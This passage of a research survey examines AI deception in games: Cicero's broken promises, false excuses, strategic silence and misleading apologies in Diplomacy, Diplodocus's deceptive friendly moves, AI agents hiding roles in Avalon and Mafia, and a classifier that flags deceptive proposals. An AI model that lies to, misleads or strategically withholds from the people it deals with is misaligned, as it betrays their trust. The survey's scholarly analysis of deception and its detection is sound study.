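People use the word "deceive" for several kinds of conduct, so counting broken promises does not settle whether a player deceived anyone. Suppose Italy wants Trieste, which belongs to its ally Austria. Italy lies if it promises to stay out of Trieste while planning to take it. If Italy means the promise but later attacks because a better opportunity comes up, it breaks its word without lying. It withholds information if it plans the attack and avoids the subject. It misleads by action if it moves an army away from the border so that Austria will stop guarding Trieste. Austria may lose Trieste through the same false belief each time, but only when Italy lies does it say something it believes is false.

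In their survey *AI Deception* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues gave examples of deception from Cicero's games and called Cicero "an expert liar". Cicero's developers maintain that it did not lie on purpose. The two sides disagree partly about what happened and partly about what words like "lie" mean.

### Deception with and without intention

The traditional definition of lying, which Park and colleagues cite from the philosopher James Mahon, is saying something one believes to be false with the intention that the listener believe it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen gives a broader definition, on which lying is just asserting what one does not believe. Both definitions require a speaker with beliefs, and it is controversial whether AI systems have any.

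Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve something other than telling the truth. By this definition, an agent deceives its opponents if it regularly leaves them with false beliefs because this helps it win, whether or not it has beliefs of its own. An accidental error, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, doesn't count. The definition is useful because outsiders can apply it without knowing how the agent works. But a handful of examples can't establish a systematic pattern unless one knows how many messages they came from.

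Other researchers include intention in their definition of deception. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. The paper's example is a weak defender that stands its ground so that its opponent, believing it to be strong, will not attack.

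Intention in this sense does not require a mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a test from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. An agent meets the test if another policy would have suited it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. Suppose Italy would rather keep its army on the border, and moves it away only so that Austria will relax. If Austria were certain to relax anyway, Italy would leave the army where it was, so Italy intended to make Austria relax.

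Applying this test to a program requires knowing how the program chooses. Cicero is an unusually good case because its designers published a detailed description of how it picks moves and messages.

### What the developers claim

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, wrote on Twitter that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", though he added that it sometimes changes its mind. Adam Lerer, another developer, said the team abandoned deception because Cicero was bad at judging how much a particular lie would hurt its later cooperation with the other player. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes both developers and raises the possibility that Lerer meant the team had first tried to make Cicero deceptive.

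Lewis's claim covers only what Cicero writes about its own moves, at the moment of writing. It doesn't cover statements on other subjects, silence, or what Cicero owes an ally when its plan changes a minute later. It also describes what the designers intended, but a small share of Cicero's messages still contradicted its plan.

### The promise to protect the North Sea

Park and colleagues take their most serious example from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England accepted, Cicero told Germany that they were ready and that England was expecting French support. Park and colleagues call this "premeditated deception". They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero had already planned the betrayal with Germany when it made the promise to England.

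The developers can reply that Cicero replanned after every message, so it could have dropped the attack before writing to England and taken it up again afterwards. Each message would then have matched its plan when it was sent. The order of the messages does not rule this out, and Park and colleagues worked from transcripts, which do not record Cicero's plans.

The second change of plan is easy to explain, although it may seem contrived that Cicero changed plans twice within a few minutes, each time matching the player it was talking to. Bakhtin and colleagues describe how Cicero predicts each rival's moves from its own conversation with that rival, because the rival does not know about deals made elsewhere. Suppose protecting England would bring Cicero 16 percent of the final score, and attacking an England that is on its guard would bring 15 percent. Cicero plans to protect England and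 truthfully says so. It then predicts that England, reassured by this promise, will move its defenders elsewhere, which raises the value of an attack to 19 percent. Cicero therefore changes its plan and breaks the promise.

It is also possible that the promise contradicted Cicero's plan, and so was false when Cicero wrote it, but slipped past the filter for such messages, which missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's test. The published design doesn't make Cicero write false promises on purpose, but it does favour one that slips through. Another filter ranks drafts by how much Cicero's planned move would be worth after the recipient reads them, and a false reassurance makes a planned attack worth more. On Ward's test, choosing the draft for that reason would count as intending its effect on England.

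A log of Cicero's plans for that turn would show which explanation is right. Without one, the evidence supports neither the word "premeditated" nor a confident claim that the promise was sincere.

Even if the developers' reply is correct, England still has grounds for complaint. A promise of support normally tells an ally what the speaker will do when orders are due, and a plan that may last only until the next message does not justify such a promise. A person who changes their mind can also warn the ally. Cicero's language model received all of Cicero's conversations as input, including the one with England, so the remark to Germany about England's expectations had a real basis. But no part of the design prompted Cicero to correct those expectations.

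*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that honesty is a property of a whole system and that many honest components can combine to produce deceptive actions. He suggests that training may have taught Cicero to prefer honest statements that later lead to profitable betrayals. The post considers this less likely because the language model took no part in that training, but still finds the general point plausible. The North Sea example can be explained without such a learned preference, by a truthful message followed by an ordinary recalculation.

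### Broken agreements and unreliable explanations

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, which both would keep their units out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues call this betrayal but do not claim that Cicero was insincere when it agreed. This fits well with the developers' description of Cicero, which openly says that it changes its plans.

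Lewis's statement that every message corresponds to a current plan covers only part of an agreement such as a demilitarised zone. These agreements usually last for several turns, but Cicero planned only the current one, so it had no plan of its own to match what it promised about later turns. Asserting something without believing it is enough for a lie on Sorensen's definition, but the traditional definition requires the speaker to believe it is false.

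In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia, a human player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then betray it. This may be true, since Cicero predicts other players' moves, but nothing ensures that its explanations reflect the calculation behind its own moves. An intent contains only moves, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions.

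*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a similar example. Cicero, playing Turkey, told a human ally that it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support the ally's move into Romania. But it was already supporting that move from Bulgaria, and had confirmed this in writing. The author suspects that the fleet was there to threaten the ally, though the game ended before Turkey did anything hostile. Cicero told the truth about the move but probably gave a false reason for it, and a filter that checks only for messages contradicted by moves would not catch this kind of falsehood.

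These examples show that Cicero sometimes left people with false beliefs and that those people lost territory as a result. They are weaker evidence for Park and colleagues' statement that it "systematically betrayed its allies", because two of the three main examples come from a single game, which Cicero won by a wide margin. Park and colleagues also do not count how many agreements Cicero kept. A later count by Wongkamjan and colleagues gave no sign that Cicero broke its promises to people more often than they broke theirs.

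### The girlfriend excuse

During one game, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes. When Cicero returned, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the developers, made the exchange public. Everyone agrees that the answer was false, and it can't be excused as a plan that Cicero later changed, because it wasn't about a plan.

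Park and colleagues call the statement a "bald-faced lie" and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust in Cicero as an apparent human. In an appendix, they go further and attribute the statement to Cicero's goal of winning by building trust.

A simpler explanation is that Cicero was imitating what human players write. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website, because players often discuss these and Cicero had no information about them. To reduce this, the team blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but the message about a girlfriend evidently got past the filter. Jonathan May, who worked on the study that counted Cicero's promises, told Lee that what Cicero says "is things a Diplomacy player has said before". That describes the girlfriend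 message well, but it is too broad for messages about moves, most of which matched a plan.

By Ward's test, the excuse was probably not intentional deception. Cicero's strategic filter scores a message only by how it changes the recipient's likely moves, and a remark about a phone call would usually change them very little. Park and colleagues' own definition requires deception to be systematic, and a single invented excuse is not. However, the excuse supported a systematic false belief that Cicero was a person. Meta's team caused that belief deliberately, since it did not tell players in the 2022 league about the AI agent and wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human.

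### How honest drafts turn into silence

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, described a less obvious kind of deception in the account that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026. He recalls that Cicero stopped writing to players it had decided to attack and sometimes claimed later to have missed their messages. It could also go quiet when an ally rejected its plan and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

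The filter for strategic value explains much of this. Suppose Cicero plans to attack an ally and drafts eight messages, some announcing the attack and others discussing a different part of the board. If the ally reads an announcement, it will defend itself, and the attack will be worth perhaps 12 percent of the final score, compared with 15 percent after a message about something else. When the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.1, the filter discards the three worst, starting with the announcements. The filter for contradictions should remove any draft that falsely promises peace, leaving messages that neither warn the ally nor lie to it.

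Zijlstra says that the strategic filter rejected every draft. The published version discards at most three of eight, so the other drafts must have failed other checks. This is plausible, because the language model had seen few honest announcements of attacks and may have written them badly. The rules for starting conversations also made Cicero less likely to write to a player it planned to attack. After the first two game years, they made Cicero try to write to a player whenever its first plan for the turn involved helping that player or attacking a common enemy with them, but not when it involved attacking that player.

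Zvi Mowshowitz had the opposite impression. *On the Diplomacy AI* lists as one of Cicero's strengths that it keeps writing to players it plans to attack, so its silence doesn't give away its intentions. Mowshowitz relied largely on one sample game, played by six copies of Cicero and one person. Zijlstra's account deserves more weight because he saw the system during its development. Both could be right about different stages of a game, because Cicero tried to write to every player on every turn of the first two years.

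The filter's choices are intentional by Ward's test. If the ally were certain to respond the same way to every draft, all eight would have the same value and the filter would discard none. It removes a warning only because of what the ally would do after reading it. This meets the first of the three conditions for deception. The other two also hold if the ally still believes in the alliance while Cicero plans to attack.

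However, silence does little to hide an attack from experienced players. Mowshowitz advises anyone whose ally suddenly writes less to expect an attack. He also points out that a player who knew how Cicero worked could exploit its honesty by checking in with it every turn. Andrew Goff told Vice that even announcing an attack did not harm Cicero's results, which suggests the silence may have gained it little.

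The later excuse is harder to defend than the silence. According to Zijlstra, Cicero would apologise for not having seen a message in time and say it would otherwise have changed its orders. But Cicero calculated a new plan whenever a message arrived, which may excuse its promise to England. Unless the message came too close to the deadline, Cicero had already taken it into account and decided on the unwelcome move anyway, so the apology was false.

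Zijlstra says players often forgave the move as an honest mistake and kept working with Cicero. If his memory is accurate, this is a better example of systematic deception than the girlfriend excuse, because the false belief recurred and helped Cicero keep its allies. It is less clear how intentional this was. Even if the language model was only copying human players, the strategic filter would tend to keep drafts that made an ally more cooperative.

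### Friendly moves before an attack

Diplodocus, the agent for no-press Diplomacy, could not lie because it could not make statements. But Zijlstra remembers a game in which it misled him. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres early on, which players would often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his where they stood. These support orders had no tactical purpose, and he read them as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

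Zijlstra read the support moves as signals because human players use them that way. Diplodocus had learned from human games when people make such moves. It is unclear whether it made them to make him less wary. It may have found that friendly moves led to undefended neighbours. It may also have copied a human habit that did not hurt its position, and attacked only when it saw an opportunity. Both explanations predict the same moves in this game. Researchers could test them by replaying the position with an Austria that stays undefended whatever Italy does, to see whether Diplodocus still offers support.

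*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes agents that learn to deceive by trial and error from agents that deliberately target what others will infer. It puts Cicero's withholding of information in the first group, arguing that Cicero has no explicit model of its opponent. That description seems to fit Diplodocus's signals, if they were deceptive at all, better than Cicero's behavior. Cicero's strategic filter does predict how each draft message would change the recipient's moves, although it does not represent what the recipient believes.

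### Disagreements about facts and about words

The table applies three definitions to the cases. "Lie" has its traditional meaning, with Cicero's plan treated as its belief about its own moves. "Intentional" means that the agent acted as it did because of the effect on the other player, as in Ward's test. "Systematic" is used as in Park and colleagues' definition.

| Case | Lie? | Intentional? | Systematic? |
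|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to protect England | Only if Cicero was planning the attack when it wrote | Not known | Not shown by one case |
| Abandoned demilitarised zone | No evidence of one | No evidence | Not shown without a count |
| Girlfriend excuse | False, but Cicero had no plan or belief about it | Probably not | No, though hiding that Cicero was an AI was |
| Silence before an attack | No, nothing was stated | Yes, where the strategic filter caused it | Yes, if Zijlstra is right |
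| "I didn't see your message" | False in most cases, though no filter checked it | Possibly in part | Yes, if Zijlstra is right |
| Diplodocus's support moves | No, nothing was stated | Not known | Not shown by one game |

The clearest factual disagreement is over the promise to England, because a record of Cicero's plans could show that one side is wrong. Both sides accept that Cicero agreed to the demilitarised zone and then turned on England. They disagree about whether an agent that drops an agreement without warning when a better option appears has deceived its ally or only changed its mind. The developers' phrase "intentionally lie" also excludes silence, which Park and colleagues' definition of deception can include.

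Most of these differences matter little to an ally deciding whether to leave a border open. If Cicero will break a sincere promise to gain a few percentage points, relying on that promise is about as dangerous as relying on a false one.

### Warning the player who receives a proposal

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, approached deception from the receiver's side. Their method calculates whether a proposal is too good to be true. A parser first extracts the moves that the proposer j suggests for the recipient i, written â_i, and the moves that j promises to make, written â_j. The moves that the players would otherwise make are a_i and a_j. Cicero's own estimate of future scores, u, then gives three quantities:

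bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

The bait is what the recipient gains by accepting, if the proposer is honest. The switch is what the recipient loses if the proposer breaks the promise. The edge is what the proposer gains by deceiving the recipient.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to support an attack on Serbia and promises to leave Venice alone. Italy can expect 18 percent of the final score if both do as proposed, or 15 percent if it keeps to its own plan, so the bait is 3 points. If Italy helps and Austria takes Venice, Italy can expect only 10 percent, so the switch is 8 points. If Austria attacks Venice, it can expect 20 percent if Italy has sent its units to help and 14 percent if it hasn't, so the edge is 6 points. A classifier uses these three numbers and the wording of the message to decide whether to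 flag it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the classifier on games between people who had marked their own lies. They tested it on 1,000 other messages from the same games, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5 percent of all messages, too many to be useful. Much stronger language models now exist, so this comparison may no longer hold.

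The method missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these, the parser found no proposed moves to evaluate because the lies concerned things like loyalty, excuses or withheld information. The method would therefore not help detect deception in Cicero's silences, its apologies or the girlfriend excuse. Even after the researchers corrected the parser's errors by hand, the classifier detected only 30 percent of the lies.

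They also ran it on Meta's collection of games, which includes messages from people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4 percent of the messages, and reviewers judged 72.7 percent of those flags to be correct. The reviewers compared promises with final orders, so this part of the test measured broken promises rather than lies. The results do not separate Cicero's messages from people's.

The one false alarm in the first test shows that the method responds to incentives to break a promise rather than to lies. Germany could have gained by breaking an offer it had made to Russia, but it kept its word. Against an agent like Cicero, a warning about such incentives may be more useful than a lie detector, because even a truthful promise becomes dangerous once the agent would gain by breaking it.

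Wongkamjan and colleagues have not yet tested the warnings on people during a game. A player who receives one would have good reason to reconsider the proposal. But since most lies trigger no warning, the player might also start to trust everything else too much.

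## Hidden roles: AI players among people in Avalon and Mafia

Lying about one's role in Mafia differs from breaking a promise in Diplomacy, which lets down someone who had reason to rely on it. Everyone in Mafia has agreed to a game in which some players must hide their role, so a mafia member who claims to be a bystander doesn't betray that kind of trust. A mafia member who confessed on the first day would let down the other mafia.

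Hidden-role games assign some players to deceive, so the others must infer whom to trust. Coleman's condition for when trust is worthwhile doesn't specify where the probability of honesty comes from, but in these games the rules supply a starting value. An ordinary Resistance member in five-player Avalon knows that two of the four other players are Spies, so each is a Spy with probability 1/2. For a bystander in an eight-player Mafia game with two mafia, the probability that each other player is mafia starts at 2/7, or 29 percent. After that, players have to rely on votes, mission results and talk.

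Knowing a player's role isn't enough to tell which of that player's statements are false. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,404 statements from 150 all-AI games of Werewolf played in Chinese. They point out that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. A skilled wolf probably tells the truth about most things, because that makes the one lie it needs easier to believe.

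### Detecting, deceiving and being believed

An agent can be good at detecting deceivers and bad at deceiving, or the reverse. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separated these skills with a four-player version of Mafia, played only by AI agents, with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the night the mafioso kills a random villager, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. The mafioso has to deny what the detective knows, so the result depends largely on which of them the remaining villager believes.

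Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

logit(p) = v · (m − d)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Suppose the detective is more convincing, with m − d = −1. The mafioso then wins 27 percent of games against a villager with v = 1, and 12 percent against one with v = 2. If the mafioso is more convincing, with m − d = 1, the same two villagers lose 73 and 88 percent of games. A more responsive villager therefore does better only if the person telling the truth is also the more persuasive one.

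In 14,000 games between ten models, a model that was good at one skill was often not good at the others. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with 85.7 percent accuracy, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.6 percent, no better than chance. In 69.9 percent of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. These are older models, so the rankings are probably out of date, but the differences between skills matter for experiments with people, because winning on the honest side does not show that an agent can deceive anyone.

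### DeepRole: Avalon without conversation

DeepRole, the self-play agent from 2019, played both sides of Avalon with people. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments in a five-player game. After each event, it multiplies the probability of every assignment by the chance that players with those roles would have acted as they did. It estimates that chance by assuming that the others play the strategies its own calculations produce. It also gives zero probability to any assignment that the events rule out, such as one in which both members of a failed mission belong to the Resistance.

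Serrino and colleagues collected 2,189 games on ProAvalon.com. The human players knew which players were copies of the AI agent DeepRole. People could chat, but DeepRole didn't read or write messages. As a Spy, it could deceive only through its actions, for instance by letting an early mission succeed. A silent person might have looked suspicious, but DeepRole's silence didn't hint at its role because everyone knew it couldn't talk.

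The best test of how DeepRole did among people is the set of 80 games in which it joined four of them. The table compares its win rates there with those of people in all-human games:

| Side | A person among four people | DeepRole among four people |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 40.3% | 51.4% (37 games) |
| Spy | 59.7% | 67.4% (43 games) |
| Both | 48.1% | 60.0% (80 games) |

The overall gap of 12 percentage points is about twice its standard error, but part of it comes from the roles the agent happened to get. It was a Spy in 43 of the 80 games, compared with an expected 32 for two Spies among five players, and Spies win more often. Weighting its results by the expected share of each role lowers its win rate to 57.8 percent and the gap to about 1.7 times its standard error. The gap for Spies alone is about one standard error. DeepRole was clearly competitive with people, but these games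 are weak evidence that it hid its role better than they did.

In most of the other games, one person played with four copies of DeepRole. The person won 38.8 percent of 1,451 such games, while a fifth copy in the same seat won 46.9 percent. That difference is too large to be chance, but the person was the only player in those games who was not a copy of DeepRole.

DeepRole could also form accurate beliefs about people's roles. When it played with four people as a Resistance member and three missions succeeded, it quickly identified the Spies. When three missions failed, this was often because it had not identified them.

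### How two failed missions clear a fifth player

The next step was an agent that could also talk. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle about how likely each player in a game is to be Evil, the equivalent of a Spy. Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve are playing, and two of them are Evil. An Evil player sabotages a mission 70 percent of the time. Alice and Bob go on the first mission, which fails. Carol and Dave go on the second, which also fails.

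Each failed party must contain at least one Evil player. There are only two Evil players, so each party has exactly one, and Eve must be Good. One Evil player is Alice or Bob, and the other is Carol or Dave. The four possible pairs are equally likely, so each of these four players is Evil with probability 1/2. Versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered 1/2 for everyone, which is wrong only for Eve.

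Now suppose a third party, made up of Alice and Eve, succeeds. A Good Alice would always let it succeed, and an Evil Alice would let it succeed 30 percent of the time. The probability that Alice is Evil falls to (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1), or 23 percent, and Bob's rises to 77 percent. Deduction can't yet settle which of them is Evil, so a player has to decide how much risk to accept.

Larger language models can solve the original puzzle, but Rahimirad and colleagues report that they struggle as games get longer and social behaviour comes into play. Their agent, GRAIL, therefore uses a probability model for most of this reasoning. A neural network estimates how likely each player is to be Evil from the parties, votes and results. It was trained on more than 100,000 game records that contained no conversation. A second calculation combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two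 players are Evil.

GRAIL's language model estimates from the chat whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or unchanged. This estimate has almost no weight in the early rounds, when players have little evidence, and more weight later. The agent supports a party only if, by its estimate, every member is more likely to be Good than Evil. The language model writes the messages that accompany these decisions but doesn't make the decisions.

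This division of labour gives the agent some protection against persuasive players. In all-AI games, a Good agent that relied entirely on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 won less often than one that used the 70-billion version. In the chat logs, the larger model tended to go along with requests from Evil players, such as "I should be in the party".

### GRAIL against human deceivers

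Rahimirad and colleagues then ran 15 on-campus sessions of six-player Avalon with 44 students. The games had no Merlin or other special roles. In each game, two people played Evil, and one person played Good alongside three AI agents. One participant did not turn up, so a fourth agent took that seat. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with agents that ran entirely on OpenAI's o4-mini, in random order. GRAIL can only play Good, so only people were assigned to deceive.

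The Good side won 10 of 15 games (67 percent) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27 percent) with o4-mini. The difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The paper calls GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study, but a side with an even chance would win at least 10 of 15 games about 15 percent of the time. No game had an all-human Good side, so it is unclear whether people in the agents' seats would have done worse. o4-mini was also a weak baseline. In 80 all-AI games each, GRAIL teams won 75 percent, teams of the full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 71 percent and o4-mini teams won 40 percent. Rahimirad and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of the human study because it responded too slowly and unreliably.

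The votes are stronger evidence than the wins. A vote for or against a party is in effect a prediction about whether it contains an Evil player. GRAIL's votes were more accurate than people's (p = 0.007) and o4-mini's (p = 0.010).

After each game, participants rated the Good players on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for whether a player made helpful suggestions or comments:

| Who gave the rating | GRAIL | o4-mini | Human Good player |
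|---|---|---|---|
| Evil players (30) | 3.88 | 2.95 | 3.57 |
| Good players (14) | 3.69 | 3.40 | no rating |

Across both groups, GRAIL's comments scored significantly higher than o4-mini's, and by a one-tailed test also higher than people's (p = 0.035). For contribution to the team's success, GRAIL scored higher than o4-mini but not higher than people. The clearest praise came from opponents, who already knew every role and didn't have to decide whether to trust GRAIL. Human teammates, who did have to decide whom to trust, rated GRAIL's comments only 0.29 points above o4-mini's, a difference that could easily be chance with 14 raters. People may also think better of players who have just won, and GRAIL won more often.

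The students did not know that AI agents were playing. The researchers ran two groups at once, so that six people were in the room for what looked like one six-player game. They split the agents' messages into sentences, added delays of five to seven seconds to imitate typing, and prompted the language models to write like college students. Some participants still noticed that they were not talking to people. Everyone had agreed to a game in which two players would hide their roles, but not to being deceived about who was human. That deception came from the experimenters, not from the game's rules or GRAIL.

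Rahimirad and colleagues also infer that people are better deceivers than language models. In all-AI games, GRAIL often became highly confident about who was Evil by the end, while against people its beliefs moved in the right direction but stayed less certain. The win rates support the inference less clearly. Four GRAIL agents beat an Evil team of DeepSeek-R1 agents in 70 percent of games, close to the 67 percent against people, but beat ReCon, an agent using GPT-4.1, in only 45 percent. The comparison is rough because one of the four Good players in the human games was a student. Rahimirad and colleagues also caution that their Good and Evil agents had different prompts.

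False statements are an unreliable sign of Evil when AI agents are playing. In all-AI games, Rahimirad and colleagues counted messages from Good agents that contradicted the record of the game. GRAIL wrote such messages 9 percent of the time with its largest Llama model and 25 percent with its smallest, and agents based on DeepSeek-R1 did so 20 to 33 percent of the time. One message blamed a player named Jane for a failed mission she had not been on. A Good agent gains nothing from a false claim like this, so it is almost certainly an error. But a human teammate who treats false claims as a sign of guilt would vote against an ally.

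### A language model among people in Mafia

Eckhaus and colleagues ran 21 Mafia games with 64 human participants, who played about two games each. The AI agent, which ran on a small version of Llama 3.1, could be either mafia or bystander. It repeatedly used one prompt to decide whether to speak or wait, and another to write the message. The first prompt encouraged the agent to speak if it had sent less than its share of the messages and to listen if it had sent more. After writing a message, the agent waited one second per word, as if typing.

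Timing matters in Mafia because players distrust extremes. In these games, the group most often voted out whoever had talked the most. The agent sent 4.3 messages per daytime phase and people sent 4.5, at similar intervals, but the agent's messages were longer, averaging 10.7 words compared with 4.2.

In one example of assigned deception from the paper, the agent played as mafia under the name Jackie and knew every role. Half a minute after the chat opened, it wrote that it was "still figuring it out", which was false but is what a bystander might write. Even so, another player asked why Jackie was already thinking so hard when the game had only just begun.

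The agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as bystander, but this is weak evidence that it deceives well. Most games had two mafia among about eight players, so with random roles the agent would have been mafia in only about five of the 21 games. Players on the same side also win or lose together, so an agent can win because its human partner lies well.

When the game ended, people had to name the AI player, and 59.6 percent got it right. Eckhaus and colleagues describe this as a struggle to detect the agent, but it is four times the success rate expected from chance. The average game had 7.9 players, so someone guessing at random among the others would have been right about 15 percent of the time. If everyone who had not recognised the agent guessed at random, about 53 percent must have recognised it. Participants also rated its similarity to a human at only 2.6 out of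 5, although they gave these ratings after learning which player it was.

Someone who was certain that Jackie was the AI agent would still have had to work out whether it was in the mafia. The study measured only whether people could identify the agent, and only at the end of the game, so it doesn't show whether those who spotted it voted any differently.

### When the impostors are all AI

In the game DoppelBot, the AI players are the deceivers. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, had middle school students chat under code names with an equal number of AI doubles. Each double ran on GPT-4o-mini and claimed to be one of the students. It was given details such as the student's hobby and favourite animal, and it rewrote its messages in the student's style. After each 100-second round, the students voted on whom to remove, and they won by removing every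 double.

At a summer camp, 79.3 percent of the students' votes on the first day correctly went to AI doubles. On the second day, the students made the doubles more like themselves by filling in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics. Accuracy rose anyway, to 86.7 percent, though the change was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

These figures are less impressive than they look. With three students and three doubles, three of a student's five possible targets are AI, so a random first vote would pick an AI 60 percent of the time. Each student could also easily recognise the double claiming to be them. The students voted after discussing their suspicions, so some may have followed the group.

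On the second day, the students relied more on information that the doubles could not have. Messages of this kind rose from 3 to 15 percent of those the researchers classified. One student asked the others what colour the wall was. The student also asked how many people were in the chat, and found that the AI counted all six players as people. Such questions work however well a double imitates someone's style, but they depend on the players knowing something the AI doesn't, such as what the room they are sitting in looks like. Strangers playing Mafia online usually share no such knowledge.

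### Why separate games are weaker evidence

Another way to compare human and AI deceivers is to let each play among its own kind and see which are harder to catch. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, generated 35 all-AI games of Mafia with GPT-4o agents. They took 28 games between people from an earlier collection, whose players had signed up through a paid online work site. A separate model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the transcripts with the roles removed and guessed the two mafia. The table shows how often it got at least one of them right, with the number of games in brackets:

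| Transcript up to | GPT-4o agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% (35) | 46.4% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51.4% (35) | 57.1% (28) |
| Day 3 | 68.8% (32) | 73.9% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78.0% (9) | 62.5% (8) |
| All transcripts | 52.3% | 58.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, regardless of the day. On day 4 the order reverses, though with very few games. The overall difference of 6 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, even when every transcript is treated as independent, although the same games appear up to four times. The AI games also had slightly more players, which makes guessing harder. Random guesses would find at least one mafia member 37.8 percent of the time in the AI games and 40.3 percent in the human ones. Measured against these baselines, the gap shrinks to about 4 points.

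The two sets of games also read very differently. GPT-4o agents wrote 269 messages per game, averaging 110 words, while people wrote 73 messages, averaging 6 words. The detector may have been worse at judging long arguments than short remarks, or may have had more exposure to one style. Kao and colleagues argue that the length did not overwhelm it, because its accuracy rose as it was given more days of play. That is some evidence that length alone was not the problem, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of text were equally easy to judge.

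Even a large and certain difference would not show that GPT-4o could fool people. Hiding a role means resembling the innocent players in the same game, and in the AI games these were other copies of GPT-4o, with the same vocabulary and habit of writing at length. A mafia member that wrote 110 words at a time among people who wrote six would stand out at once, though they might suspect it of being an AI rather than mafia. In shared games, unlike a detector that reads a finished transcript, the people the deceiver has to convince can question it, change their votes and punish a bad answer.

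Kao and colleagues also treat everything a mafia player writes as a lie, which makes the data easy to label but mixes lies with true and neutral remarks. Cui and colleagues deliberately avoid this by comparing ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers and describing the differences as signs of a role, not of lying. In their all-AI games, wolves used slightly more words of both certainty and uncertainty. Wolves also used more emotional emphasis, but this result depended almost entirely on one Chinese word, *tai*, meaning "too". The word doesn't always express emotion, and one wolf had used it to argue that two matching reports were too much of a coincidence.

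Three people who did not know the roles rated 392 statements, and they scored wolves higher on four of six traits, including excessive self-defence. Five language models guessed a speaker's side from a single statement and were right 61 to 70 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. That is far from enough to convict anyone on one remark, but a Werewolf player hears many remarks before voting. The study included no games between people, so it can't show whether human wolves give themselves away more or less than AI ones.

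### Deception by more capable models

The AI agents that deceived people in these experiments were DeepRole, which could not speak, and two small language models that are much weaker than the best current models. There is little published evidence on people facing a strong recent model in the deceiving role, and most evidence about stronger models comes from other kinds of test.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, tested models on positions from more than 80 televised Werewolf games between people. The models had to choose what the best player on the winning side said or did next. About half of the models scored below 0.50, which the paper takes as a clear gap in deception and other skills. One sample question has nine options, so random guessing would score about 0.11 on it, and a score below 0.50 can still be well above chance. The test also counts any other choice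 as wrong, even one that might have fooled the same opponents.

An all-AI study suggests that language models often evade instead of lying outright. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents played 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew. The impostors mostly gave vague or ambiguous answers and seldom stated falsehoods, but their evasion gave them no consistent advantage. The paper concludes that the agents were being defensive rather than deliberately lying, but an impostor that answers vaguely to avoid being voted out is still trying to mislead the crew.

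More recent models seem much bolder. Patel reports that evil teams in his all-AI games of Blood on the Clocktower carried out secret schemes together and improvised bluffs, though he also saw limits in their long-term planning. The good teams pooled their information to expose such schemes, so detection appears to have improved as well. That makes it hard to predict how people would do against these models. Someone who caught the 2025 Mafia agent by its long messages might find no similar clue in a newer one, but they could still use the evidence of votes and failed missions, which does not depend on how well the deceiver writes.

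## Bargaining: honesty when people and AI agents negotiate a deal

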